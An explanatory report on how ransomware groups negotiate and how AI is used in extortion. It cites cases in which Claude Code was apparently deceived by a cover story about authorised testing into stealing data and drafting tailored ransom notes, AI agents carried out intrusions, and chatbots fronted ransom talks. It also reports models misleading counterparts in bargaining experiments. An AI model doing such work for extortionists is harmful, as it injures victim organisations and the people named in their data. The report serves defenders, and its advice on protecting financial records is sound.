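# AI agents as extortion negotiators: how to detect, limit and refuse them

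## How a ransom negotiation works

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Data extortion means demanding money in return for not publishing stolen data, with or without encryption. Many groups do both, copying the files before encrypting them so that they can still threaten a company that has good backups. If the company refuses to pay, the group puts its name and data on a leak site, which is a website the group runs for this purpose. Encryption is becoming less common, partly because it takes work to deploy. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report by a firm that handles these cases for victims, describes a shift towards groups that only steal data and threaten to publish it.

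In both versions the victim and the criminal haggle while the crime is still going on, which is unusual for a crime and fairly new. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to around 2016. Before then, most groups named one fixed price, but afterwards they seem to have learned that they earned more by negotiating.

Software now handles some of the communication in ransom negotiations. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given, so it can draft or translate messages and summarise contracts. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal.

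### The parties

Most large groups run ransomware-as-a-service. Phipps and Nurse (2026) explain in *Inside ransomware groups* that a core group writes and supports the software, while affiliates use it to carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) used Bitcoin's public ledger to trace ransoms paid to LockBit, the most widely deployed ransomware in the world in 2022. In 16 of the 19 cases they traced, 19% to 20% of the money went to an address that LockBit controlled. The rest presumably went to the affiliate.

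An affiliate wants this victim's money, but the group also needs the next victim to believe that paying works. Compass Security's *LockBit breach insights from a ransomware group's internal data* (2025) mentions two cases in which LockBit's managers had to step in before a paying victim got the decryption tool. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware negotiation tactics have turned into a business process* (2026), Dave Ross of the intelligence firm Intel 471 describes groups that divide the work further, with separate researchers, negotiators and staff who apply public pressure. So the counterpart, meaning whoever or whatever writes the extortionist's messages, may never have touched the victim's network.

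A victim that can afford one hires a response negotiator, a specialist who talks to the extortionist on its behalf. Security firms differ in how much of this work they will do. According to CyberScoop's *The thin line between saving a company and funding a crime*, CrowdStrike and Mandiant do not negotiate for clients, while Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 negotiates but will not handle the payment. Negotiators are not licensed. Some charge a percentage of the ransom, which gives them a reason not to negotiate a lower one.

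A lawyer supports the negotiator by working out whom the company must notify and whether it can legally pay this particular group. The insurer, if there is one, may cover the ransom, the lost business or both. It often recommends the response firm too, according to Lewis Silkin's *Considering making a ransomware payment* (2024), which summarises British guidance. Insurers and lawyers now influence the technical response as well. *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, studies that influence through 69 expert interviews.

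Police and governments would rather victims didn't pay. The Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI guidance for organisations during ransomware incidents* (2024) cites a joint statement in which member governments strongly discouraged payment. But *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents*, which the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, wrote with insurance industry bodies, accepts that some victims will pay, and aims to make ransoms smaller as well as fewer.

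### From first contact to payment or publication

The attackers leave a note on the victim's machines with a way to contact them, usually a chat page. Meurs and colleagues argue that a group will negotiate only where it expects the ransom to be worth more than the time spent negotiating; the small victims of mass attacks get a low fixed price and no discussion. Many victims who could negotiate never make contact. Compass Security counted 97 of 208 LockBit chat records in which the victim did.

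Meurs and colleagues print part of a chat with a group named Akira that follows a typical order. Akira opened with what reads like a form letter, saying it was preparing a list of the data it had taken and asking whether the person had permission to negotiate for the organisation. Once the victim said yes, Akira named a price of $1,000,000 and offered to decrypt two or three uploaded files as proof. In the same message, it admitted that it had taken no data, contradicting its opening message. When the victim asked whether the price was negotiable, Akira asked for a counter-offer.

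Test decryptions like Akira's are common because they easily show that the key works. When the threat is publication, extortionists can prove they have the stolen files by sending a list or a few samples, but they have no way to prove that the files have been deleted.

The demand usually rises with the victim's size. Ross, in the Help Net Security piece, puts it at roughly 1% to 5% of annual revenue, or $400,000 to $2 million for a company with revenue of $40 million. LockBit's leaked demands ranged from $2,000 to $2 million.

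Few extortionists expect victims to pay the opening demand. A negotiator at the response firm NSB Cyber told Information Age that its cases had averaged a 48.75% discount. Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates* gives examples of demands cut from $120,000 to $40,000 and from $80,000 to $50,000. In 237 transcripts from 23 groups, Meurs and colleagues found that discounts were more common in longer exchanges. No victim in an exchange of ten messages or fewer got a discount, and none paid. In exchanges of more than a hundred messages, 86% of victims got a discount and about 45% paid.

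Victims who mean to pay have more to talk about, which may explain why negotiations with more messages ended in payment more often. The data show only an association, not that sending more messages leads to payment. In a separate set of 481 incidents, negotiations that lasted more days ended in payment less often.

The counterpart sets a deadline and warns that it will then raise the price or publish the data. Experienced negotiators know that groups rarely carry out the standard threat to double the ransom after 48 hours, according to Meurs and colleagues. But *Xoxo to Prague*, an analysis of the LockBit chats by the security team Cisco Talos, reports several cases in which the demand did rise after the deadline. CyberScoop reports that negotiations last anywhere from a couple of hours to three months.

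Most incidents end without a payment. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80% of Coveware's cases did, and the victims who paid gave a median of $400,000 and an average of $1,025,278. These figures cover only one firm's cases and can change sharply between quarters; the median had been $150,000 a quarter earlier. A victim that pays for decryption normally gets a tool, though it may not restore everything. In the LockBit cases, the tool arrived a median of 94 hours after first contact. A victim that pays to keep stolen data private gets only a promise that the group will delete it. After police took down LockBit's operation in February 2024, the group was found to have kept data it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

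### Ceiling, floor and anchor

Each side enters the chat with a hidden limit, beyond which it would prefer no deal. The victim's limit is the ceiling, the most it would pay, and the extortionist's is the floor, the least it would accept.

Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a working decryption key would save it $300,000 in lost production and rebuilding. If nothing else affects the decision, that is the most it would pay. The affiliate would refuse anything under $80,000. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no deal, and they bargain over how to split the $220,000 difference. If the manufacturer had good backups, the most it would pay might have been $50,000, and no negotiating skill would have produced an agreement.

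An anchor is an opening figure that pulls later offers towards it. A high anchor also makes the discount misleading, because the percentage off depends mostly on how high the extortionist started. Suppose the affiliate opens at $1,000,000 and the manufacturer answers with $60,000. Halfway between them is $530,000, far more than the manufacturer can justify, so the affiliate comes down in large steps and the manufacturer feels that it is winning. They close at $280,000, a 72% discount that leaves the manufacturer just $20,000 better off than if it had never replied. If the affiliate had opened at $400,000 and they had settled halfway, at $230,000, the discount would have been about 42%, but the manufacturer would have paid $50,000 less.

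Because the break-in is already done, attackers can gain from even a small ransom, and they occasionally accept one. Kurtis Minder, a response negotiator, told CyberScoop that the attackers of a charity offering free breast cancer screenings came down from $2 million to $5,000, a sum they said covered their costs. But a group that accepts little from one victim gives the next a reason to offer little, and Meurs and colleagues suggest that some ransomware services keep their prices rigid for that reason.

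The most valuable figure for an extortion group to learn is the most a victim would pay. Angelo Martino, a response negotiator at an American firm, gave the BlackCat group the insurance limits and negotiating positions of five victims he was supposed to represent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. In one chat that CyberScoop quotes, he told a BlackCat affiliate to keep refusing the client's offers until Martino found out the most it would pay. Groups without an informant have to look for that figure in the stolen files.

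### The leaked LockBit chats

The best view of that search comes from 208 chat records in the database behind LockBit's management panel, which an intruder stole and then published in early May 2025. The chats run from December 2024 to the end of April 2025. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 of them to see whether affiliates were following a common playbook.

They kept only the attackers' messages and converted each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages with similar meanings. An algorithm then sorted the messages into 24 clusters. They had a language model propose a short label for each cluster, checked the labels by hand, and discarded four clusters that were mixed or trivial (one held little besides "ok" and "yes"). They then split the messages into 148 interactions, starting a new one after any gap of more than three hours, and counted how often one kind of message followed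 another within an interaction.

The ten most common themes are mostly routine. Two are price negotiation, and three others are the introduction with its demand, the time window and the request for payment. Four concern decryption: the free test, the handover of the tool, the instructions for running it, and the wait for the technical team to supply it. A LockBit affiliate therefore seems to have spent much of the conversation on something close to customer support. Only one theme is a threat to destroy or publish data.

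The affiliates also used stolen documents to estimate the most a victim could pay. Several times they pointed to a victim's insurance contract and said the policy could cover the cost. Another affiliate cited the balance on a victim's bank statements. Compass Security describes what may be the same case, in which a company pleaded hardship and the attackers replied with its bank statement. Cisco Talos reports that when another victim said it could not raise $100,000, the affiliate asked why seven directors could not find $14,000 each. These tactics require someone to go through a great many files.

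The study supports a list of recurring moves, but it is weaker evidence for a playbook than its diagrams suggest. The clusters barely separate. The 24-cluster version scored 0.124 on the silhouette score, a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, and two of the ten most common clusters got the same label. The order of the stages is even less reliable. Many conversations began before the captured records start, and the three-hour rule splits slow exchanges, so no stage follows the theme of introduction and demands in the final playbook.

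The list also covers only one group over about four months, during a weak period for that group. Police had severely disrupted LockBit the year before, and 62 of the 75 accounts on the panel were tagged "newbie". The ransom addresses in the chats received 6.77 bitcoin in total, or around $700,000 at the exchange rate the paper uses elsewhere. Compass Security counted 16 payments, 17% of the victims who made contact, and warned that LockBit may have deleted some of its successful cases. In the transcripts that Meurs and colleagues collected, LockBit gave an average discount of 7.7%, and 6.7% of its victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of roughly 20% to 40% and were paid about a third of the time.

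## What AI has been doing in extortion talks

LockBit's affiliates found victims' insurance policies and bank balances by going through stolen files. A language model can do that reading much faster than a person, and it can also write the message that quotes the policy back to the victim. Security firms have reported both uses since 2025, along with chatbots that answer victims and a few attacks in which, supposedly, no person took part at all. Headlines about AI negotiating ransoms cover all of these, although they differ a great deal in how much the model does. The reported uses fall into five levels:

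- The model analyses stolen data, and people use what it finds.
- The model drafts messages, which a person checks and sends.
- The model advises a person on what to demand, what to threaten or when to concede.
- The model fronts the chat, and a person takes over at some point.
- The model runs the talks alone, from the first message to the payment or the leak.

Only the last two levels involve an automated counterpart, meaning one whose messages a language model writes and sends without a person approving each one. A single operation can use a model at several levels at once.

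Nobody outside a criminal group can see everything AI does in its extortion talks. A provider (a company that trains a model and offers access to it) can see what a criminal asked the model to do, but not the criminal's later conversation with the victim elsewhere. A response negotiator can read that conversation but has to guess whether a person or an AI wrote the criminal's messages. The criminals know both, but they have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, because looking advanced attracts affiliates and frightens victims.

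### GTG-2002 and the view from the provider

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). It describes how a criminal operation the company labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. GTG-2002 relied entirely on threatening to publish the data and didn't encrypt the victims' files.

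Claude helped at nearly every stage of the break-ins, then sorted the stolen records and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It wrote a separate ransom note for each victim, with exact financial figures, staff numbers and threats tailored to the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher.

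Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in the data. Such a plan is useful in a negotiation even if the criminal never sells anything, because knowing what the data would fetch elsewhere gives them a basis for setting a minimum ransom.

The plans go somewhat beyond drafting, towards advice. Anthropic also published an example of the kind of report Claude produced after a break-in. Its section of negotiation recommendations lists the victim's weak points, including its status as a government institution, the risk of regulatory penalties and the political consequences of a leak. Anthropic labels all its published examples as simulated, so they illustrate the kind of text Claude wrote but don't reproduce it.

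The account is strong evidence that a model did this work, because Anthropic was investigating the use of its own product and didn't have to infer a model's involvement from prose style. But the account ends with the ransom notes. Each note gave the victim an email address, and Anthropic doesn't describe any replies, haggling or payments. The account also leaves unclear how independent Claude was. Anthropic credits it with "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to word the demands, but a person had given it standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing, and that person already wanted money before Claude did anything.

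### FulcrumSec and the view from the chat

FulcrumSec, a data extortion group that appeared in late 2025, seems to use models for the same kind of reading, but here the evidence comes from the other side of the talks. *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), a quarterly report by the security firm GuidePoint Security, describes a negotiation over a large and complicated database. GuidePoint doesn't name the victim, but the data included customers' loan histories.

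FulcrumSec explained to the victim how it had linked people's identities across the database. In GuidePoint's re-creation of the message, the group says that nearly every table shared one key, so a single query could connect a customer's name to a driving licence, a bank account and much else. It adds that the victim had disguised some identity numbers too weakly to protect them. FulcrumSec evidently wanted to convince the victim, before discussing the price, that scattering the data across tables and disguising some of it would not limit the harm from a leak.

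GuidePoint infers from three things that a model did the analysis. The work was more complex than anything the group had shown it could do, the language was unusually precise, and the negotiation was too short for a person to have untangled the database. But FulcrumSec told the victim in its message that the shared key in the victim's design made the linking "trivial". If that was true, a competent analyst might not have needed long. The language isn't conclusive either, because GuidePoint compares FulcrumSec with groups whose members are not native English speakers, and FulcrumSec's members may be native speakers.

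FulcrumSec's own claims, several of which are collected in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026), support GuidePoint's guess. After breaching the technology company Avnet in October 2025, the group said it had used ChatGPT to summarise Avnet's data and had charged the cost to an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet. In June 2026 it told the news site DataBreaches that it had taken 1.3 terabytes of data from Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Wegovy. This included five undisclosed drug programmes and some private AI models used in drug discovery. FulcrumSec said that a team of AI agents had analysed those models, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. Its opening demand was $25 million.

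These are boasts, and a victim will take a threat more seriously if the extortionist seems to have understood the data. But a security firm's suspicion and a criminal's boast have different weaknesses as evidence, so together they make it likely that FulcrumSec uses models to read what it steals. They don't show that a model chose the $25 million. Like any anchor, an opening demand is also a poor guide to what Novo Nordisk would have paid.

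GuidePoint says most groups look the victim up in a commercial database such as ZoomInfo or Crunchbase and base their demand on what the company appears able to afford. FulcrumSec instead justified its demand by pointing to the contents of the files and the damage that publishing them would do. GuidePoint thinks this gave the group little reason to lower its demand, although it reports neither the amount nor how the negotiation ended.

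Arete (2026), another firm that responds to attacks, said that in the first half of the year criminal groups "appeared" to be making more use of AI to find the valuable parts of stolen data. Its announcement gives no numbers, and the word "appeared" suggests that Arete's staff, like GuidePoint's, inferred the use of AI from what the criminals seemed to know.

### Drafted messages and an imaginary lawyer

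FulcrumSec also uses models to write for people outside the chat. According to Uren, it produces detailed reports on its own break-ins, with a logo, and gives them to journalists and researchers to put more pressure on the victim. Its report on the Avnet breach, which it gave to vx-underground, an account that follows malware, listed all the stolen files and explained what they were, what the group's motives were and how the logo was designed. vx-underground said this left nothing to research or write. Uren suspects that FulcrumSec was writing for lawyers who might bring a class action when it described Novo Nordisk's security as catastrophic.

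GuidePoint's other example is DragonForce, a ransomware service that has existed in various forms since 2023. The group has claimed in negotiations and in advertisements to affiliates that it has lawyers on staff, implying that it knows what a victim must report to regulators and what the leak could cost the victim in court. GuidePoint calls the claim "almost certainly false" and believes the supposed lawyer is a language model.

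The first half of that claim is easy to accept, but GuidePoint doesn't give enough support for the second. It prints no DragonForce message and cites no technical trace of a model. A group can lie about having lawyers without any software, and DragonForce may have copied a competitor. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, lists an in-house legal service from the Qilin group among the ransomware innovations of 2025. A model could add detail to the bluff, such as the right regulator and the reporting deadline, so that it would hold up if the victim asked a question. But GuidePoint only infers that DragonForce has used one this way.

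Polished English is also weak evidence of AI use. GuidePoint notes that analysts used to treat clumsy English as a weak clue to where an attacker lived, and that even Google Translate left recognisable traces. Language models leave far fewer. A group with no fluent writers can now sound professional, which helps it with unprepared victims. Once someone pastes an AI-drafted paragraph into a chat window, the victim's side has little evidence that a model wrote it. AI drafting is probably widespread because it is cheap and easy, but for the same reasons nobody can say how widespread it is.

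### Chatbots that answer first

An AI model can also message victims directly. The best-known case is Global Group, a ransomware service that someone using the name "$$$" announced on a criminal forum in June 2025. In July, Picus Security reported that an AI chatbot greeted victims on the group's negotiation page.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports that the page invited the victim to upload an encrypted file for a free test decryption and displayed a countdown while the threats to publish escalated. Picus's analysts read chat transcripts in which the demand reached 9.5 bitcoin, about $1 million at the time. Affiliates could follow the negotiations on a phone, set the deadlines and speak to victims themselves. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* likewise reports that people could review what the chatbot was saying.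 Picus thought the chatbot's advantage was that it saved labour, since it could keep a negotiation going when no affiliate was available, in more languages and time zones than a small group could cover.

Transcripts are better evidence than most claims in this area have, but they show only what victims received, not what produced it. SC Media lists several older groups, including Black Basta and Hive, whose chat pages sent automated replies and scripted threats. A similar script could produce a greeting, an invitation to test a file, a countdown and a series of harsher warnings. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Axios explains how Picus distinguished a language model's messages from a script's, or from those of an affiliate who had stepped in. Global Group also had a motive to exaggerate, because the chatbot was one of the few things it had to advertise. Picus concluded that the service was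 a rebranding of two earlier ones with very few new features.

Global Group didn't last long enough to show whether its chatbot earned it any money. *Global Group* (2025), by the French security firm Intrinsec, concluded that the group had few affiliates. It had claimed more than 30 victims since early June 2025, but it named no new ones after 20 August and its leak site went offline. ISACA calls it defunct. The tracking site Ransomware.live lists 38 victims and a "last seen" date in September 2026, so someone may have revived the name, or at least one of its web pages. None of these sources reports how many victims paid after talking to the chatbot.

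Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, says that a group called FunkSec also used chatbots to negotiate, but makes the claim in half a sentence and describes no conversation.

*Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments* (Urosevic) reports a broader claim that Paul Caiazzo, chief threat officer at the security firm Quorum Cyber, made at a Canadian insurance conference. Caiazzo said his team "often" finds that it is talking to an AI chatbot at first, which he called a new development over the previous year. By his account, the bot poses as a person and gathers information from the victim. A live criminal takes over once the case crosses some threshold, for instance when the demand reaches a certain amount or the process takes too long.

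Caiazzo's account has some value as evidence because it describes the team's own cases. But the reported remarks include no transcripts, number of cases or names of groups, and a firm that sells help with extortion profits from new threats. The handover from a bot to a person is especially hard to verify, because a victim would see much the same sudden change of tone at a certain price if a junior criminal called in a senior one. Groups that already employ separate negotiators, like those Dave Ross of Intel 471 described, would produce that change without any AI.

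The arrangement would still make commercial sense. A few hours of a skilled criminal's time cost almost nothing compared with a ransom that might reach several hundred thousand dollars, but they could take most of the profit from a victim who might pay $5,000. Josh Taylor, an analyst at the security company Fortra, describes the same division of labour in the company's *Hackers are using AI bots to scale ransomware negotiations*, with AI providing scale and people handling the complex or valuable victims. His account agrees with Caiazzo's, but it describes a general pattern and doesn't add a specific case.

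Both may be right about the groups they have in mind, but other groups may work differently. Allan Liska of the intelligence firm Recorded Future told Axios that some ransomware groups focus heavily on AI, while others wait to see what succeeds and then copy it. Global Group operated only briefly, so it gave the groups that wait little to copy.

### Talks without a person

GuidePoint judges that criminals use AI much as everyone else does, to do existing work more productively. In its view, fears of a new class of catastrophic AI attacks were still "largely unrealized" in the second quarter of 2026. It thinks that models improve the negotiating skills of the least capable groups the most. A group that once wrote badly and guessed how much to demand can now write well and cite the victim's own records. GuidePoint expects more of this in the near future, mainly in messages and data analysis,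 with more elaborate uses staying rare for longer.

Claims of full autonomy seem to contradict that view. The boldest is reported in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026), which covers a case that the security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER and called the first ransomware attack an AI agent planned and executed from end to end. But Uren points out that the ransom note asked for payment to a sample address from Bitcoin's documentation.

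GuidePoint and Sysdig disagree partly because they are addressing different questions. GuidePoint mostly denies that AI has given criminals new kinds of attack, while Sysdig says that an attack needed no human to direct it. Both would be right if an agent carried out an ordinary break-in without human direction.

Events since GuidePoint's report support this for the intrusion itself. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) summarises what the security firm Sophos learned about the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. The attackers gave AI agents stolen logins and a list of objectives. With little further direction, the agents mapped networks, searched for passwords and moved from machine to machine, and in some networks they gained administrative control. Three of those victims later appeared on the group's leak site. People still handled the initial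 break-in and the release of the ransomware. Caiazzo's statement to the insurance conference that such advanced uses were still largely the work of states now looks out of date.

Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a second, similar case from November 2026, in which an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware attacked a group of British schools. Bitdefender, the security company that investigated, never saw the attacker's machine, so it inferred the use of a model from the timing of commands. After a failed command, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. The argument is more careful than GuidePoint's about FulcrumSec because it rests on measurements that another analyst could check,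 but it concerns the intrusion, not the bargaining.

Neither case shows AI agents in the talks with victims. CloudSEK (2026), a threat intelligence firm, found a directory that an affiliate of Aur0ra (which it spells Aurora) had left open on the internet. Its contents showed the affiliate using an AI coding assistant, in Russian, to plan attacks. A key recovered from the ransomware also let CloudSEK read a completed negotiation. It followed a familiar course, with an opening demand, a deadline tied to publication and a settlement, and CloudSEK mentions no AI in it. A model could still have drafted the messages, but the affiliate's known use of AI was in planning.

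Lone hackers have also struggled to turn access into money. Uren describes two of them. One used several language models to breach nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and the other, in Ethiopia, broke into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Uren concludes that technically minded criminals use AI to hack and sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. That is too simple, since Uren also reports that the established INC and Lynx groups have links to an AI-driven hacking campaign. But the two hackers' trouble is what one would expect if payment depends partly on reputation. A victim has to believe that paying will work, and a newcomer has no earlier victims to point to, however well a model writes the messages.

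Analyzing stolen data and writing ransom notes are the well-documented uses, because Anthropic could examine what its own model did. How often criminals use models for either is still unknown. There is less evidence of models giving advice. Anthropic shows Claude preparing plans before the talks began, but none of these cases shows a model coaching a criminal from one offer to the next. Chatbots that open the conversation probably exist, according to two firms that have dealt with them or read their transcripts, but what runs those chatbots is less certain. Talks that a model conducts alone are the least documented, and none of the cases here covers one from the first message to a payment.

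Such talks could still be happening despite that last gap. Agents that can take control of a company's network can probably also negotiate a price, and a response negotiator might not realise they were dealing with one. A leak like LockBit's from a group that uses a chatbot could show which messages the model sent, when a person stepped in and which victims paid.

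## How automation changes the bargaining and the price

Economic models of extortion suggest that an automated negotiator could change a ransom by changing any of four things: how much the victim stands to lose, how accurately the extortionist can estimate that loss, which side delay hurts, and what the haggling costs. Two models of ransomware negotiation cover the first three. Neither includes a language model, but it is fairly easy to see where one would fit.

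### A kidnapping game for encrypted files

*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) adapts a model of kidnapping by the economist Reinhard Selten. In Selten's game, a kidnapper names a ransom, a negotiator makes one counter-offer, and a kidnapper who rejects it may kill the hostage. In the ransomware version, an attacker who takes offence at the counter-offer abandons the talks, and the victim never gets its files back.

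Each player knows something the other doesn't. The victim knows what its files are worth to it, while the attacker has to estimate this from public accounts and stolen documents. The victim's response negotiator has dealt with the group before, so the victim knows roughly how often the group's decryption tool works and how readily the group walks out. The attacker has already spent money on the tool and on the estimate, which leaves three possible outcomes:

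| What happens | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker walks out | Loses what it spent | Loses the files |
| The victim pays and the tool works | Gains the payment, less what it spent | Loses the payment |
| The victim pays and the tool fails | Gains the payment, less what it spent | Loses the payment and the files |

If the attacker demands R and the victim offers C, the chance that the attacker accepts is (C/R)^a, where a measures the attacker's aggression. An offer of the full demand always succeeds, and an offer of nothing always fails. The victim's best offer works out as:

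a/(1 + a) × chance that the tool works × value of the files

The last two terms give the tool's worth to the victim. The victim offers somewhat less than that, because lowering the offer a little saves money and adds only a small risk of losing the deal. The more aggressive the attacker, the less the victim can lower the offer. Demanding more than the victim would offer doesn't raise the offer, and it makes a walkout more likely. An attacker who knew the value of the files would therefore demand exactly what the victim would offer, and the victim would pay without haggling.

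In this model, the two sides haggle only because the attacker has to guess what the files are worth to the victim. An attacker that guesses too low collects less than it could have, while one that guesses too high receives a counter-offer and may end the negotiation. Ryan and colleagues calculated the attacker's most profitable combination of aggression, spending on the tool and spending on the estimate, and found that the victim's best offer is then 67.5% of the value of the files. For the manufacturer in the earlier example, to whom a working key was worth $300,000, that would be about $202,500.

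The attacker's profit is 30.4% of the value of the files, after spending 9.1% on the tool and 10.4% on the estimate, so it must be collecting about 50% on average rather than 67.5%. Errors account for the difference. A language model that reads stolen files could reduce both those errors and the cost of avoiding them. If a model produced an equally accurate estimate for a tenth of the cost, the attacker's profit would rise from 30.4% to almost 40%. That saving alone wouldn't raise the ransom. The ransom would rise if the attacker used the model to make a better estimate, which would also let it bargain more aggressively with less risk of driving away a victim who would have paid.

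The model fits real discounts poorly. At the most profitable level of aggression, an attacker offered half its demand would walk out about 96% of the time, yet the response firm NSB Cyber reported an average discount of almost half. Real groups lower their demands over many messages, while the model has a single exchange, which Ryan and colleagues warn readers not to take literally. The model also leaves out the threat to publish stolen data. Ryan and colleagues explain walkouts as a way to keep future victims afraid, but the attacker's payoff in the model includes no benefit from future victims.

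### What waiting costs

*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2025) models a negotiation in which the two sides take turns making offers while the victim's losses grow. The later the decryption key arrives, the less it saves, so the most the victim will pay falls as the talks go on.

Suppose the manufacturer's $300,000 loss builds up at $10,000 a day for 30 days. The two sides alternate daily offers, starting with the affiliate, whose floor is still $80,000. By day 22 a key would save the manufacturer only $80,000, so day 21 is the last day on which a deal could leave anyone better off. On that day the affiliate could demand the key's full remaining value, $90,000. The manufacturer would therefore have to offer $90,000 on day 20, because the affiliate could get that much by waiting. On day 19 the affiliate could demand $100,000, because waiting would cost the manufacturer the same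 $90,000 plus another $10,000 in lost production. Working backwards, the affiliate's demand is $10,000 higher for every two days earlier, and reaches $190,000 on day 1.

The manufacturer does best to accept at once, so the delay never happens, but the threat of it still sets the price. That price, $190,000, is exactly halfway between the original ceiling and the floor. Zhang and colleagues also get a halfway price in a simpler case where the victim's loss doesn't grow with time.

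An automated counterpart could answer at any hour, which would shorten each round. In this model, shorter rounds barely change the halfway price, so faster replies would speed up the deal more than they would raise the price. The attacker's own patience may matter more. The model assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting, apart from the victim's falling ceiling. That is nearly right for a chatbot but wrong for a person who has other victims to deal with. In most bargaining theory, the side that loses by waiting gets a worse price.

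The halfway result also depends on assumptions that are harder to accept. Each side must know the other's limit, and the attacker must hand over a working key as soon as the victim pays, because an accurate reputation system would punish it for cheating. LockBit's paying victims waited a median of 94 hours from first contact for their decryption tool. When Zhang and colleagues remove the reputation system, a rational victim refuses to pay because the attacker gains nothing by keeping its word. A company paying to keep stolen data private is in a similar position. The harm from a leak also doesn't shrink day by day, as the value of a late key does.

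Zhang and colleagues also propose automating both sides. Each would enter its limit into an encrypted calculation, which would set a price without revealing either figure. In tests the calculation took less than 53 milliseconds. Both sides have a reason to enter their true limits only because the arrangement sometimes requires the attacker to hand over the key without payment, and an extortionist seems to have little reason to comply.

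### Small victims become worth the trouble

Neither model includes the cost of the attacker's negotiating time. Suppose a small firm has a 20% chance of paying $8,000, so the case is worth $1,600 on average. A human negotiator whose time costs $2,000 would lose $400, so a sensible group wouldn't bother. An automated negotiator that costs $50 would make $1,550. These figures are only illustrative, but the gap is wide enough that even large errors wouldn't change the result. If the chatbot were clumsier and only 10% of victims paid, it would still make $750 per case.

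At a 20% chance of payment, the human breaks even on a ransom of $10,000 and the chatbot on one of $250. Automation would therefore make it profitable to extort firms that can pay only an amount between the two, though the people who run them may think they are too small to be targets. These firms are also the least able to hire a response negotiator.

Larger cases still justify a person's time. If a victim might pay $400,000, a skilled human negotiator who raises the chance of payment by one percentage point adds $4,000 on average, twice what the negotiator costs.

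This example is limited because criminals already extort small victims without negotiating, by setting one low price for everybody. Automation would partly replace that fixed price with haggling, so some victims might pay less and others more. The $50 also leaves out the cost of breaking in. Cheaper negotiation adds few new victims if breaking into each one still takes a skilled intruder a week, although the Aur0ra group's use of agents suggests that this cost is falling too.

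### What the ceiling is worth to an extortionist

Now suppose a group attacks many companies whose ceilings are spread evenly between $100,000 and $500,000. It can't tell them apart, so it makes the same final demand to all of them, and each company pays if the demand is no higher than its ceiling. If the group demands $100,000, every company pays, but those with higher ceilings would have paid more. If it demands $400,000, only a quarter of them pay. The group collects the most by demanding $250,000, which 62.5% of the companies pay, for about $156,000 per victim when averaged over all victims.

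If the group knew every company's ceiling, it could demand exactly that amount. Every company would pay, and the average payment would be $300,000. Of the extra $144,000, about $78,000 would come from companies that would have paid anyway but would now pay more. The other $66,000, approximately, would come from companies that would have refused to pay $250,000 but would pay a demand set at their ceiling. Better information therefore raises both the share of victims who pay and the amount.

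Even rough information would considerably increase what the group collects. If stolen files showed only whether a company's ceiling was above or below $300,000, the group would demand $300,000 from the upper half and $150,000 from the lower half. It would collect an average of about $206,000 per victim. That increase over having no information is roughly a third of what it would gain by knowing each company's exact ceiling.

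This makes some ordinary company documents far more sensitive than they look, especially now that groups such as FulcrumSec seem to use models to read what they steal. Extortionists can get a company's revenue from a commercial database, so hiding it achieves little. They can better estimate the most a company would pay from its insurance policies and their limits, recent bank statements, cash forecasts, and any plan that says how much it would pay. A company should keep few copies of these documents, store them away from its general file servers, and encrypt them with keys that an intruder on the main network can't reach. After a break-in, the people deciding on an offer should communicate outside the affected network and share the figure with only a small group. They should also find out which financial records were stolen before discussing money with the extortionists, because a plea of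 hardship fails if the extortionists have the bank statements.

### How language models bargain

The example assumes that the extortionist makes full use of what it knows, but experiments suggest that language models fail to do this, at least without special training.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each trial, two copies of the same model played the buyer and the seller for up to six rounds. Sometimes both knew the other's limit, and sometimes only one did. When only one did, the uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gain with all five models, over 80 trials per condition, although in theory the informed side should take most of it.

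The opening offers explain much of this. A model without information about the other side's true limit opened beyond it in about two thirds of trials, which gave it an aggressive anchor. The informed model opened more gently and conceded more, perhaps because it had information that a deal was possible. It also misled the other side about its own limit, but this didn't help it.

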